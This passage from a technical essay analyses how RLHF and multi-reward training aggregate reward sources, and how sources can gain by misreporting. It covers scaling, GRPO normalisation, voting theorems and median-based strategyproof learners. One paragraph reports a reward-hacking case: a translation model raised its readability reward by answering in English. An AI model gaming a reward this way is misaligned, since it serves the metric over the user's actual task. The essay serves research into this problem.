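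Variance is easier to estimate because it only takes a sample of policies and their returns, and a comment under the same post recommends it for that reason. But the estimate depends on which policies the designer samples. In a long task, most random policies may accomplish nothing, so a source that rewards the outcome would show almost no variance and receive an enormous weight. The post also points out that variance changes when one duplicates an existing policy or splits a situation in two by an irrelevant detail, while the range stays the same.

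### Moving weight between issues

Under range scaling, C has more weight on issue 1 than it needs. B and C win that issue by 0.58, while C loses issue 2 by 0.25. So suppose C reports (−0.3, −0.7) instead of (−0.67, −0.33):

- On issue 1, the sum is 0.75 − 0.67 − 0.30 = −0.22.
- On issue 2, it is 0.25 + 0.33 − 0.70 = −0.12.

The learner switches to (−1, −1). C's return rises from 1 to 3, and total welfare falls from 2 to 0. Truthful reporting is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. The absolute values of C's weights still add up to 1, so rescaling doesn't change C's report.

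Unlike a plain exaggeration, this lie can hurt C if C shifts too much weight. It works if C keeps between 0.08 and 0.42 of its weight on issue 1. If C moves everything to issue 2, A wins issue 1, the policy becomes (+1, −1), and C gets −1. To avoid that, C needs to know roughly what the others report.

C's lie also lets A win issue 1 by reporting (0.98, 0.02), because B's and C's reports against A on that issue now total only 0.97. The policy is then (+1, −1), and A's return rises from −4 to 2. The total return is −2, the worst of the four corner policies.

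B can prevent all this with a false report of its own. Suppose B reports (−0.45, 0.55) while A and C are truthful. The sums are −0.37 and 0.47, so the policy is still (−1, +1). To win both issues, C would need more than 0.30 on issue 1 and more than 0.80 on issue 2, but it has only 1 to divide. Winning only issue 2 would leave it worse off than it is now. A would need more than 1.12 on issue 1, which also exceeds its total of 1, and B already has its favourite policy. No source can gain by changing its report, so this is a Nash equilibrium. It includes one false report but produces the same policy as honest reporting. B's weight on issue 1 has to stay roughly between 0.33 and 0.50, because C could win issue 2 if it were higher and A could win issue 1 if it were lower.

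It would be hard to make the rule strategyproof and still use these weights. According to *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, when preferences are separable and every outcome is possible, strategyproof rules decide each issue solely by which voters favour it. How much voters care about that issue relative to others can't affect the result.

### Range voting and relative utilitarianism

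In range voting, voters score every option on a fixed scale and the option with the highest total wins. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, mention it as one use of range scaling. They see range voting as a possible way to reach an equitable agreement even if there is no fact about how one person's utility compares with another's.

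A source has even more room to lie when it scores whole policies than when it divides weight between issues. If the three sources honestly score the four corner policies from 0 to 1, (−1, +1) wins with 1.92 and (−1, −1) comes second with 1.67. C honestly scores these two 0.67 and 1. If C reports 0 instead of 0.67, the total for (−1, +1) falls to 1.25 and C's favourite, (−1, −1), wins. C still scores its true best policy at 1 and its true worst at 0, and has misreported only one policy in between.

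Cotton-Barratt and colleagues object to range scaling for a related reason. They mainly consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is right and wants to give each theory an "equal say". In one of their cases, she is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose best and worst outcomes involve ten billion lives, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. Range scaling makes lying to a murderer to save her family as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. The second theory then determines almost every choice, because it puts every option at one end of the scale or the other. A reward source can deliberately report its rewards in this pattern, and C did so in part when it gave its second choice a 0.

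Economists call the range rule relative utilitarianism. Dhillon and Mertens show in *Relative Utilitarianism* (1999) that it is the only rule satisfying a weakened version of Arrow's axioms for collective choice. The main axiom they weaken is independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that the collective ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two. They drop the part that prevents strength of preference from affecting the collective ranking.

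Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, give a simpler derivation. Suppose a planner moves a little probability from one person's best option to that person's worst, and compensates by moving probability from a second person's worst option to their best, with nobody else affected. A relative utilitarian is indifferent when the two amounts are equal, whoever the people are. Börgers and Choo derive this from three axioms and a requirement to respect unanimous preferences. One axiom requires that the exchange rate between two people not depend on anyone else's preferences, which rules out extra weight for a minority. The derivation starts from people's actual preferences, so it doesn't address whether they would report them honestly.

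However, the failure of independence creates a reason to lie. If the running example had a third issue that B values at 12 and the others don't care about, B's scaled values would become (−0.13, 0.07, 0.80). The sum on issue 2 would then be 0.25 + 0.07 − 0.33, slightly below zero, so the learner would switch to a casual tone even though no source's preference about tone had changed. B's return would be 13. If B reported 1 on the third issue instead of 12, it would still win that issue because no other source opposes it, and its scaled value on issue 2 would be large enough to win that issue too. B's return would rise to 15. Total welfare would also rise, from 12 to 14, so a lie under range scaling is not always harmful.

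Sobel (2001), in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*, analyses what happens when everyone lies. In his game, several people share a stock of goods. Each reports a utility function, which must be increasing and concave (so additional goods matter less and less), and the relative utilitarian rule chooses the division. Sobel compares the results with those of a market in which everyone has the same income and prices balance supply and demand. He proves that any division such a market could produce with people's true preferences, subject to a constraint on the market, is also a Nash equilibrium outcome of the reporting game. Under further conditions, there are no other equilibrium outcomes in which each person sticks to one report.

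This is reassuring about fairness, because lying leads to a division in which everyone has equal purchasing power. But a market division may not maximise the sum of scaled utilities. It also matters that each person in Sobel's game consumes their own share, while a single policy has to serve all the reward sources.

### When a source doesn't know the other reports

Variance scaling doesn't stop C either. If C reports (−0.6, −0.8), whose squares add up to 1 as the rule requires, the sums are −0.55 and −0.04 and the policy is again (−1, −1). *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that lying can be advantageous under every scaling method, unless one utility function alone determines the result or the method sometimes fails to make a change that would benefit all of them. The post adds that Cotton-Barratt found variance scaling resistant to lying in some circumstances where a utility function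 is chosen without knowledge of the others, though its author says he didn't fully understand this point.

A simple calculation shows how this could work. Let $w_j$ be the weight that a source puts on issue $j$, in the direction it favours. Suppose it has no idea which issue will be close, and believes that each extra unit of weight adds the same amount $p$ to its chance of winning, whatever the issue. Winning an issue instead of losing it is worth $2|v_j|$ to the source, so its weights gain it

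$$2p \sum_j |v_j|\, w_j$$

in expectation. Variance scaling requires $\sum_j w_j^2 = 1$. The expected gain is then largest when the weights are proportional to the true values, which is an honest report. Range scaling requires $\sum_j w_j = 1$, and the source does best to put everything on the issue it values most. All three sources in the running example would then put all their weight on issue 1. The learner would get that issue right but would know nothing about tone, and if it tossed a coin, the expected total return would be 1 instead of 2.

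The result depends on the source not knowing where extra weight would help it most. If a unit of weight adds more to its chance of winning on one issue than on another, the best weights under variance scaling are proportional to $p_j|v_j|$, and the source shifts weight towards the close issues. One of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' arguments for variance scaling also assumes complete uncertainty about the rest of the electorate. Under this assumption, they find that only variance scaling makes a tiny increase in a theory's weight equally valuable by each theory's own standards.

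The same calculation applies to quadratic voting. In its simplest form, voters receive a fixed number of credits to spend across several issues, and casting $n$ votes on an issue costs $n^2$ credits. One vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4 and three cost 9. The total of the squared votes is therefore fixed, as it is for the weights under variance scaling. With 100 credits, an honest C would spend 80 on politics and 20 on tone, which buys 8.9 and 4.5 votes. To carry out its lie, it would spend 36 and 64, for 6 and 8 votes. The quadratic price removes the incentive to put everything on one's favourite issue, but a voter who knows where the vote will be close can still gain by concentrating there. (Other versions sell the votes for money, which adds the question of what a vote is worth outside the election.)

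### Per-reward scaling in current training

Developers of language models now often train on several rewards at once, such as one for a correct answer and one for the right format. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the model writes a group of responses to the same prompt. The algorithm scores each response by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. Developers have usually added the rewards first and normalised the total. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 instead normalise each reward separately and add the results, which amounts to variance scaling within each prompt.

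Rescaling is meant to stop one reward from accidentally dominating the others. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that under ordinary GRPO the rewards with the highest variance have the most influence. They trained a small Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Under GRPO the readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while the accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English. A separate language model judge preferred the GRPO-trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When each reward was normalised separately, the figure was 68.8%. Ichihara and colleagues also prove that, with separate normalisation, multiplying a reward by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves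 the ranking of responses unchanged.

Differences in scale can be large. *Two is better than one* describes a training run in which one of two rewards dominated the updates by roughly a factor of ten when the developers added them before normalising. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) gives a different reason to normalise rewards separately: the model quickly learns to earn the format reward, which then makes up most of the total and dilutes the accuracy reward.

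In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about losing information. Suppose two responses are each scored on two rewards, which can be 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same score of 0.71 whether it earned one reward or both. Normalising each reward separately gives that response 0.71 for one reward and 1.41 for both. In their mathematics experiments, separate normalisation raised accuracy on a competition benchmark by up to 6.3% for one model and 2.3% for another.

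Putting rewards on the same scale still didn't guarantee them equal influence. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to earn than another, the model tended to optimize the easy one even if the developers gave the harder one a larger weight. Giving the easy reward only when the response also met a threshold on the hard one worked better.

When a reward model sees almost no difference between the responses, the variation in its scores is mostly noise, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that noise to the size of a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved the quality and variety of responses in a setting with noisy rewards. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from leaving it out of ordinary GRPO, but their rewards checked format and correctness against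 fixed criteria and so had less noise to magnify.

These papers treat rewards as signals to balance, not as reports from parties with something to gain. If competing parties supplied the rewards, scaling within each prompt would fix each source's influence on that prompt, so a source couldn't move weight from one prompt to another. But it would also ignore which prompts the source cares about. A source that was almost indifferent between the responses could get full influence by reporting a tiny difference. It would contribute nothing only if its scores were all equal, as *What to Edit Next* (2026) notes for its own five rewards. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to scale across all the decisions someone might face, partly so that some decisions can count more than others.

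A source could also submit the same reward twice under different names. Under Ichihara and colleagues' formula, two unrelated rewards each have a correlation of 0.71 with the training signal. If one source submits its reward twice, that reward's correlation rises to 0.89 and the other's falls to 0.45. Rescaling limits the influence of each reward separately, so the designer also has to know which rewards come from the same source.

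## Medians, and the limit on voting without payments

After rescaling, C could still gain by lying, and no cleverer formula could have removed every such opportunity. This follows from a theorem about elections that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. Suppose voters may rank the alternatives in any order, and a rule picks a winner from their rankings without using chance. If at least three alternatives can win, and no voter can ever gain from a false ranking, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets their favourite among the alternatives that can win, whatever the other voters want.

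The theorem doesn't apply to a majority vote between two alternatives, but somebody has to choose the two before hearing from any voter. Adding chance to the rule doesn't help much either. Gibbard extended the result to lotteries in 1978. As Kleine Buening and colleagues state the extension, a strategyproof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and "duples", rules that only choose between two fixed alternatives. One such lottery draws a voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice.

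### Turning an election into a learning problem

To apply the theorem to RLHF, Kleine Buening and colleagues turn an arbitrary election into a reinforcement learning problem with one state and one action for each alternative. Each action has its own feature, so a source can assign any values to the actions. Each voter becomes a source that values its first choice at 1, its second at $1-\delta$, and its $j$-th choice, for $j \ge 3$, at $\delta(m-j)$, where $m$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is tiny. The source ranks the actions as the voter did, but it is nearly indifferent between its top two and gets almost nothing from the rest.

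Any method that turns reports into an action can now be used as a voting rule. The rule converts the voters' rankings to values, runs the method on them, and elects the alternative that corresponds to the chosen action. If no source can gain by lying to the method, then no voter can gain by misreporting their ranking. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that the method is either a dictatorship or has at most two possible outcomes.

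Suppose there are three sources and three actions, $\delta$ is 0.01, and the method always obeys source 1.

| Action | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $a_2$ | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 2.99 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

The method picks $a_1$. If the learner switched to $a_2$, source 1 would lose only 0.01, while the other two would gain 2 in total. With $k$ sources, the same construction yields a total of 1 where almost $k$ was possible. The suboptimality in average welfare approaches $(k-1)/k$ and the approximation ratio approaches $1/k$, which is what Kleine Buening and colleagues mean by a strategyproof method performing up to $k$ times worse than the best policy. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the learner knows every report exactly.

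A method limited to two actions can do even worse. If there are at least four actions, all the sources may agree that two of the excluded actions are the best, and the method then earns almost no reward.

For randomized methods, Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example in which each source has a private favourite and all sources share a second choice. Many actions could be that shared choice, and duples can't give all of them much probability, so at least one rarely wins. The dictatorships pick private favourites, each worth 1 to one source and almost nothing to the others. The lottery therefore earns a total of about 1, while the shared second choice would have earned nearly $k$.

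This step needs a small correction, because a rule can let one source decide everything without always giving it its favourite. A learner could draw a source at random and toss a coin between its top two choices. A source gains nothing by lying to this learner, since it does best by naming its true top two. But the learner picks the shared second choice at least half the time, so it earns at least half of what is possible in this example. The bound holds again if each source has many private favourites and ranks the shared action just below them, because a lottery over its first few choices then misses the shared action.

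The result is about the worst case, and it depends on sources being able to rank the actions in any order. Often they can't. In the running example, a source's return is the sum of its values on two issues. The four corner policies can stand in 24 different orders, but (ignoring ties) only eight of them can come from such a sum. No source can rank (+1, +1) first and (−1, −1) second, for example. If the designer knows that preferences have some such structure, the theorem no longer applies, and honest rules that aren't dictatorships become possible. (Charging sources for their influence is another way out.)

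### The median on a line

In the classic case, preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the possible outcomes lie on a line, each source has a favourite point, and it likes outcomes less the further they lie from that point on either side. Suppose three sources want a chat assistant to bring up politics in 10%, 30% and 80% of conversations, and the learner adopts the median request, 30%. The source that wants 80% gains nothing by asking for 100%, because the median stays at 30%. It can change the median only by asking for less than 30%, which would move the outcome further from what it wants. Similarly, the source that wants 10% can only raise the median, and the source that wants 30% already has its favourite. If the learner used the average instead, the outcome would be 40%, and the source that wants 80% could raise it to about 47% by asking for 100%.

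We can also see this by listing what each source can obtain. When the others ask for 10% and 30%, the source that wants 80% can get any result from 10% to 30%, and an honest report gets it 30%, the closest to what it wants. The other sources' reports fix this range, or menu, and its own report only selects from it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* shows that every strategyproof rule has this form when returns are linear. The other sources' reports fix a menu for each source, and the rule adopts a policy that is every source's favourite on its own menu. It is difficult to find menus for which such a policy always exists. Nobody has a complete list of the rules that achieve this for sources that care about expected returns, even for lotteries over a few alternatives.

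Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that when outcomes lie on a line, a designer can add fixed points to the reports before taking the median. The designer sets these points before any reports arrive, and they count as extra reports. With $n$ sources and $n-1$ fixed points, the median of all $2n-1$ numbers is strategyproof. Moulin also proved that these median rules are the only rules based on the sources' favourite points that are strategyproof, treat the sources alike, and never pick an outcome when another would suit some source better and none worse.

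The designer can get quite different rules by choosing different fixed points. In the politics example, one fixed point at each end of the scale gives the ordinary median of the three requests. Two fixed points at 0% select the lowest request, since the median of 0, 0, 10, 30 and 80 is 10. Two at 50% keep the assistant at 50% unless all three sources request less or all three request more.

Moulin's rule also reproduces the outcomes of Wu and colleagues' game between two influencers. In that game, false reports left the average at 3 when the influencers' targets lay on opposite sides of the centre, and at 2 when the targets were 1 and 2. The median of the two true targets and a fixed point at 3 gives the same outcomes without anyone lying. The revelation principle predicts that such a truthful rule exists.

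### A median for each issue

With several issues, the learner can take the median report on each and then choose the best policy for those medians. In the running example, the reports on issue 1 are 3, −2 and −2, with median −2, and those on issue 2 are 1, 1 and −1, with median 1. The learner picks (−1, +1), which maximises welfare.

The lies that worked earlier fail with the median. If A reports 500 on politics, the median is still −2, and if C reports −3 on tone, the median is still 1. A source can change the outcome on an issue only by switching to the side it opposes, which can only hurt it on that issue.

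The learner needs only the sign of each median, and with an odd number of sources that is the majority's sign. The rule therefore produces the same policies as capping reports when every source exaggerates to the cap, but sources can now report their true values without losing anything. With an even number of sources, the designer has to avoid the usual practice of averaging the two middle values. If two sources report 1 and −2, the average is −0.5, and the first source can make it positive by reporting 3. Taking the lower of the two middle values, or including one fixed extra report, prevents this.

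The argument also works only if the learner can settle each issue without affecting the others. Each policy produces some average amount of each feature, and Kleine Buening and colleagues explicitly assume that the set of achievable averages is a hyperrectangle (a box in any number of dimensions), so every combination of amounts within the limits is available. The assumption rules out the construction behind the $k$-times bound, where the features were action probabilities and raising one meant lowering another.

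Without the box, a source can again gain by exaggerating. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example of a false dislike, action $a$ has the features (1/2, 1/2) and action $b$ has (3/4, 0). These don't form a box, because moving from $a$ to $b$ raises the first feature and lowers the second. Suppose three sources have the values (1, 0), (3, 2) and (0, 1). The medians are (1, 1), so $a$ scores 1, $b$ scores 0.75, and the learner picks $a$. If the first source reports (3, 0) instead, the medians become (3, 1), so $a$ scores 2, $b$ scores 2.25, and the learner picks $b$. The first source's true return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, although the other two sources prefer $a$.

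In a language model, the assumption would require features such as length and detail to vary freely, but they don't. A designer could try to define features that vary freely, but Kleine Buening and colleagues don't discuss how and leave restricted sets of policies to future work.

### What the median gives up

The median doesn't reflect how much more one source cares than another. Suppose A's value on issue 1 is 5 instead of 3. The values then add up to +1 on each issue, so the best policy is (+1, +1), with a total return of 2. The median on issue 1 is still −2, so the learner picks (−1, +1), where A gets −4, B gets 3 and C gets 1, for a total of 0.

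With three issues, the rule can choose a policy that gives every source less reward than the opposite policy would. Suppose each of three sources values a different issue at 3 and the other two at −1. On every issue, two sources outvote the one that values it at 3, so the learner sets all three issues to −1. Each source gets −3 + 1 + 1 = −1. Setting all three to +1 would give each source 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, but no source can bring about that policy by changing only its own report.

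Strategyproofness only covers a source that lies alone, so sources may still do better by acting together. Suppose A has its original values, (3, 1), but C's are now (−1, −2), so C cares more about tone than politics. If every source reports honestly, the outcome is still (−1, +1). A and C each lose the issue they care about more, so they could agree to trade votes, with C supporting politics and A supporting a casual tone. Each cell of the table gives A's return and then C's.

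| | C votes honestly | C votes for politics |
|---|---|---|
| A votes honestly | −2, −1 | 4, −3 |
| A votes for a casual tone | −4, 3 | 2, 1 |

The trade leads to (+1, −1), which raises A's return by 4 and C's by 2 but lowers B's from 3 to −3. Total welfare stays at 0 because the three sources' values on each issue add up to zero. The trade would raise the total if B cared less about politics and lower it if B cared more.

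Because the voting rule is strategyproof, each trader does best by breaking the deal and voting honestly. If C keeps its promise, A gets 4 by voting honestly and 2 by keeping its own promise, and the same is true for C. This protects B as long as A and C can't check each other's reports or sign a binding contract. It doesn't protect B if one organisation controls both A and C, because that organisation can coordinate their reports without relying on promises.

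### Estimating the medians from comparisons

All this assumes that sources report their values directly. With comparisons, the learner has to estimate them, and an estimate can have the wrong sign. Kleine Buening and colleagues' algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is designed for this case. (An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of values that makes the observed answers most probable.) It has four steps:

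1. For each source, fit a vector of values to that source's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Around each estimate, draw a confidence set, meaning the vectors that remain plausible given the data. The set shrinks as the source answers more comparisons, and it is narrower for features on which the compared options differed more.
3. Pick one vector from each source's set and take the median on each feature. Repeat this for every possible choice of vectors, and collect the resulting medians.
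4. For each policy, find its lowest return under any median in the collection. Choose the policy for which this lowest return is highest.

The last step is pessimistic. Researchers use pessimism when a learner has to work from a fixed dataset, because it steers the learner away from policies that look good only because there is little data about them.

The running example shows the effect of pessimism if we replace the algorithm's ellipsoids with intervals. Suppose the learner knows A's values to within 0.5 and B's and C's to within 1.5. On issue 1, the median lies between −3.5 and −0.5, so the learner safely chooses −1. On issue 2, A's value lies between 0.5 and 1.5, B's between −0.5 and 2.5, and C's between −2.5 and 0.5, so the median could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1.5. Either a formal or a casual tone could be wrong, so the learner hedges by setting $z_2$ to 0, and total welfare is 1 instead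 of 2.

B can now gain by exaggerating. If it answers as though its value on issue 2 were 3, its interval becomes 1.5 to 4.5. The median on that issue is then at least 0.5, so the learner chooses a formal tone and B's return rises from 2 to 3. This is why Kleine Buening and colleagues claim only approximate strategyproofness. They prove that honesty is exactly optimal when the learner observes every source's values directly, and say the remaining incentive to lie comes from estimation errors and the size of the confidence sets.

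B's lie also raises total welfare from 1 to 2. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that this is typical, because a source's best strategy never reverses the sign of a value, and exaggeration only makes the learner more certain of signs that were already right. But those signs are the majority's, and when A's value on issue 1 is 5, the majority's choice gives less total welfare than the alternative. A learner that hedged would then do better than one that B and C had made certain.

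Hedging also depends on where the designer puts zero. The learner chose a half-formal, half-casual mix because scores in the running example range from −1 to +1. If the designer had scored a casual tone as 0 and a formal tone as 1, the learner would have chosen an entirely casual tone under the same uncertainty. As with the worst-off rule, comparisons can't determine where zero belongs.

### How much data the guarantee takes

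Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\eta$, source $i$ can gain no more than

$$\text{const} \cdot \kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\eta)}{n}}$$

by misreporting. Here $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of sources, and $n$ the number of comparisons per source. To halve the bound, the learner needs four times as many comparisons from each source.

The factor $\kappa_i$ measures how well source $i$'s comparisons cover the available policies. If $z_\pi$ is the vector of average feature amounts under policy $\pi$, and $\Sigma_i$ records how much the compared options differed on each feature, then

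$$\kappa_i = \max_\pi \sqrt{z_\pi^\top \Sigma_i^{-1} z_\pi}.$$

In the running example, if half of A's comparisons concern only politics and half concern only tone, $\kappa_A$ is 1. If only 1% concern tone, $\kappa_A$ rises to about 5, and A needs 25 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

A learner that works from a fixed dataset usually needs data covering only the best policy, because pessimism keeps it away from the others. Strategyproofness requires broader coverage, because it must hold whatever the other sources send, and what they send determines which policy A's report affects. The learner could therefore choose a poorly covered policy, so the maximum in $\kappa_i$ runs over all policies. If the designer only wants honesty to be a Nash equilibrium, it is enough to cover the policy that results when everyone is honest. A source can't worsen its own $\kappa_i$, because the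 factor depends on which options the learner shows it, not on its answers.

The constant is large because it grows with $2 + e^{LB} + e^{-LB}$, where $L$ is the greatest length of a feature vector and $B$ the greatest length of a source's vector of values. This expression is about 90 for the running example. If the rest of the constant is 1, $\kappa_A$ is 1 and $\eta$ is 5%, the bound falls to 0.1 only after nearly five million comparisons per source. A picks the policy with more politics 99.8% of the time, and the learner can infer little about the size of A's value from such one-sided answers. The actual incentive to lie probably disappears much sooner, since the learner needs only the sign of the value, which a few dozen answers would usually establish.

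Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the results from single decisions to tasks with $H$ steps, in which sources compare whole sequences of actions. The exponent becomes $HLB$. With $LB = 1$ and ten steps, the exponential factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the required number of comparisons grows with the square of this factor.

### Does the median find the best policy?

The second guarantee is about welfare. If all sources are honest, then with high probability the suboptimality is at most

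$$\text{const} \cdot \sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\eta)}{k}} \;+\; \text{const} \cdot k\,\kappa^* \sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\eta)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa^*$ measures how well the data cover the welfare-maximising policy, for the source whose data cover it worst. The first term is the price of using a median instead of an average, and the second is the price of estimating the values.

The first term shrinks as sources are added, but the second grows. To keep the second term constant while doubling the number of sources, the learner needs about four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total. The extra factor of $k$ arises because the proof replaces true values with estimates one source at a time and adds up the errors. It remains even if all sources have the same preferences. This may be a weakness of the proof rather than the rule, because on a single feature, if every report moves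 by at most 0.1, so does the median, however many sources there are.

The first term has a more serious problem. It rests on a lemma that assumes the sources' value vectors are drawn independently from a sub-Gaussian distribution, meaning extreme values are at least as rare as under a bell curve. Every distribution with a limited range qualifies. According to the lemma, the distance between the median and the average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$ as the number of sources, $k$, grows.

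That is false for a lopsided distribution. Suppose each source values an issue at 1 with probability 0.3 and at 0 otherwise. As sources join, the average approaches 0.3 and the median approaches 0, so the gap between them approaches 0.3. The proof bounds the share of sources that lie more than a given distance above or below the mean, then treats that share as well under one half, but here 70% of the sources lie 0.3 below the mean. The lemma holds for a bell curve, where the mean and the median coincide and many sources lie close to both. Symmetry alone isn't enough. If each source's value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the median of an odd number of reports is always +1 or −1, while the average approaches 0.

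A small change to the example makes the learner choose the wrong policy. Suppose the 70% value the issue at −0.1 instead of 0. The mean is now 0.23, so the best policy sets the issue to +1. But the median is −0.1, so the learner sets it to −1, and average welfare is −0.23 instead of 0.23. The learner chooses the best policy only if most sources value the issue at 1. With 101 sources drawn this way, the chance of that is below one in 10,000, and it keeps falling as more sources join.

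The conclusion that the algorithm converges to the best policy therefore also requires that no minority cares so much more than the majority that the mean and the median have opposite signs. Better mathematics can't remove this condition for separable issues because, according to the textbook chapter *Aggregation*, strategyproof rules for such issues can respond only to which sources are on which side.

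In the abstract of the version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Kleine Buening and colleagues still state that the algorithm converges to the optimal policy as the numbers of sources and samples increase. The only conditions they name concern policy coverage. They mention no experiments in that abstract and report none in the March 2025 version, so support for the algorithm comes from the proofs.

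### Voting on each query

A result from August 2026 dispenses with the box. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, the issues to vote on are the choices that the model will face after training, which need not line up with features such as tone or length. Each query $z$ offers two responses whose features differ by a vector $\alpha_z$. If the model picks the first response with probability $p_z$, its "impact" is

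$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\alpha_z\left(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right],$$

and a source with the value vector $\theta$ gains $\theta^\top\psi$ compared with a model that tosses a coin on every query. The sum has a separate term for each query. A source that votes for the response it likes less can only lose on that query, and it gains nothing on the others, even if features such as length and detail always occur together.

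Each source votes for one response per query, and the learner turns the votes into a probability of giving each response. Any such rule is strategyproof if an extra vote never lowers a response's probability and a unanimous vote makes it 1. Majority vote is one example. Another sets each response's probability to its share of the votes, so a response with two votes out of three appears two-thirds of the time. On average, this has the same effect as picking a source at random for each query and obeying it, so it is a random dictatorship. The designer doesn't need a separate model for each source, because a single model can reproduce the average effect exactly or as closely as desired.

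In the running example, sharing out the probability gives the policy (−1/3, +1/3). A gets −2/3, B gets 1 and C gets 1/3, for a total of 2/3, compared with 2 under the majority vote. Moulin's rule gives the same result with fixed points at −1/3 and +1/3. Sharing does less harm than the majority vote when the majority is wrong. In the earlier case where A values politics at 50, it gives a total of −15 instead of −45, still far below the best possible 47.

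Ordinary RLHF is close to this second rule. When developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one model, the fitted model has the same impact as one that draws a labeler at random for each query and gives that labeler's answer. This requires the training queries to have the same distribution as the queries the model later receives.

The effect on honesty depends on how consistently labelers answer. By the Bradley–Terry formula, an honest A picks the formal tone 88% of the time. If A picks it every time, the model's probability of a formal tone rises from 62.7% to 66.7%, and A's return rises by about 0.08. A can't exaggerate any further than that. As honest labelers become more consistent, they approach this limit without exaggerating. The only way left to lie is to pick the response they don't prefer, which moves the model the wrong way, so RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote on each query.

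This is compatible with the earlier finding that C can gain by lying under pooled RLHF, because that learner adopted only the policy with the highest fitted score. It never had to choose between the other policies, so C could misreport its preference between two of them without losing anything. In the August result, the model acts on every comparison with the fitted probability, so each false answer leaves the liar worse off.

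Real training falls somewhere in between. Halpern and colleagues describe the standard objective, under which the trained model's probability for a response is proportional to the original model's probability times $e^{\beta r}$. Here $r$ is the fitted reward and $\beta$ controls how far the model may drift from the original. When $\beta$ is large, a small difference in reward shifts a lot of probability. As developers optimise harder, the model comes closer to giving only its highest-scoring response, and there is more opportunity for lies like C's.

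Random dictatorship can also achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best welfare, whatever fixed weights the sources are given. This again happens when a small group with a strong preference faces a large majority with a weak one. *Algorithmic Impact* also tests the rule on people's recorded choices in four areas: kidney allocation, distribution of donated food, trolley problems, and responses from language models. The rule lost only a limited share of the attainable welfare in these data. People choosing between kidney patients or food recipients mostly agreed on the direction of each preference and differed in its strength, which is when a vote loses least. The 2,387 people who compared language model responses disagreed more about direction, and some ended up worse off than under random answers. This also happened under the welfare-maximising model and ordinary RLHF.

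Those strengths of preference come from fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to each person's choices, so they partly reflect how carefully people answered. The participants also had no reason to lie, since they weren't training a model that would later make decisions affecting them. The data are therefore evidence about how much welfare is lost under honest voting, but not about how people would behave under rules that reward exaggeration.

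## Giving each source a fixed budget of votes

Separate votes on each issue don't reflect whether a source has more at stake in one issue than another. To combine rewards that have no common unit, Shelton gives every source the same budget of votes to divide among the learner's states, so more votes can go where the source has more at stake. The learner casts the votes on each source's behalf, using what it has learned about that source's returns.

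### How the learner spends the votes

In each state $x$, source $s$ spends an effort $\alpha_s(x)$, which is a share of its budget, and divides it among the available actions with a vote $v_s(x,a)$. Its efforts add up to 1 over all states, its votes add up to 1 within each state, and none of them can be negative. The policy is the effort-weighted average of the votes:

$$\pi(x,a) = \frac{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)\, v_s(x,a)}{\sum_s \alpha_s(x)}.$$

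If one source spends 0.6 of its budget on a state and another spends 0.2, the first controls three-quarters of the probability there.

The votes are a poor record of what the sources want. Shelton gives an example with one state and two actions. One source wants only the first action, and the other wants an equal mix. The second source gets its mix by voting entirely for the second action, which offsets the first source's vote. If the first source then leaves and the learner keeps the old votes, it will take the second action every time, which neither source wants. The learner therefore stores an estimate of each source's return and recalculates the votes whenever a source arrives or leaves.

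The estimate has the form

$$\hat R_s(\pi) = b_s - a_s \sum_x \beta_s(x) \sum_a p_s(x,a) \log\frac{p_s(x,a)}{\pi(x,a)}.$$

Here $p_s$ is the source's preferred policy, and $\beta_s(x)$ is the importance it assigns to state $x$, with the importances adding up to 1. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the learner follows the preferred policy in that state, and it grows without limit as the learner's probability of taking an action in the preferred policy approaches zero. The constants $a_s$ and $b_s$ account for the units of the source's rewards. They don't affect which votes are best for the source, so it gains nothing by doubling all its rewards.

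To fit the estimate, the learner tries many policies and records the average reward each source gives under each one. Apart from a constant, the formula is linear in the products $a_s\beta_s(x)p_s(x,a)$, so least squares can find them, constrained to be non-negative.

The learner then uses the estimated returns to look for a Nash equilibrium in votes:

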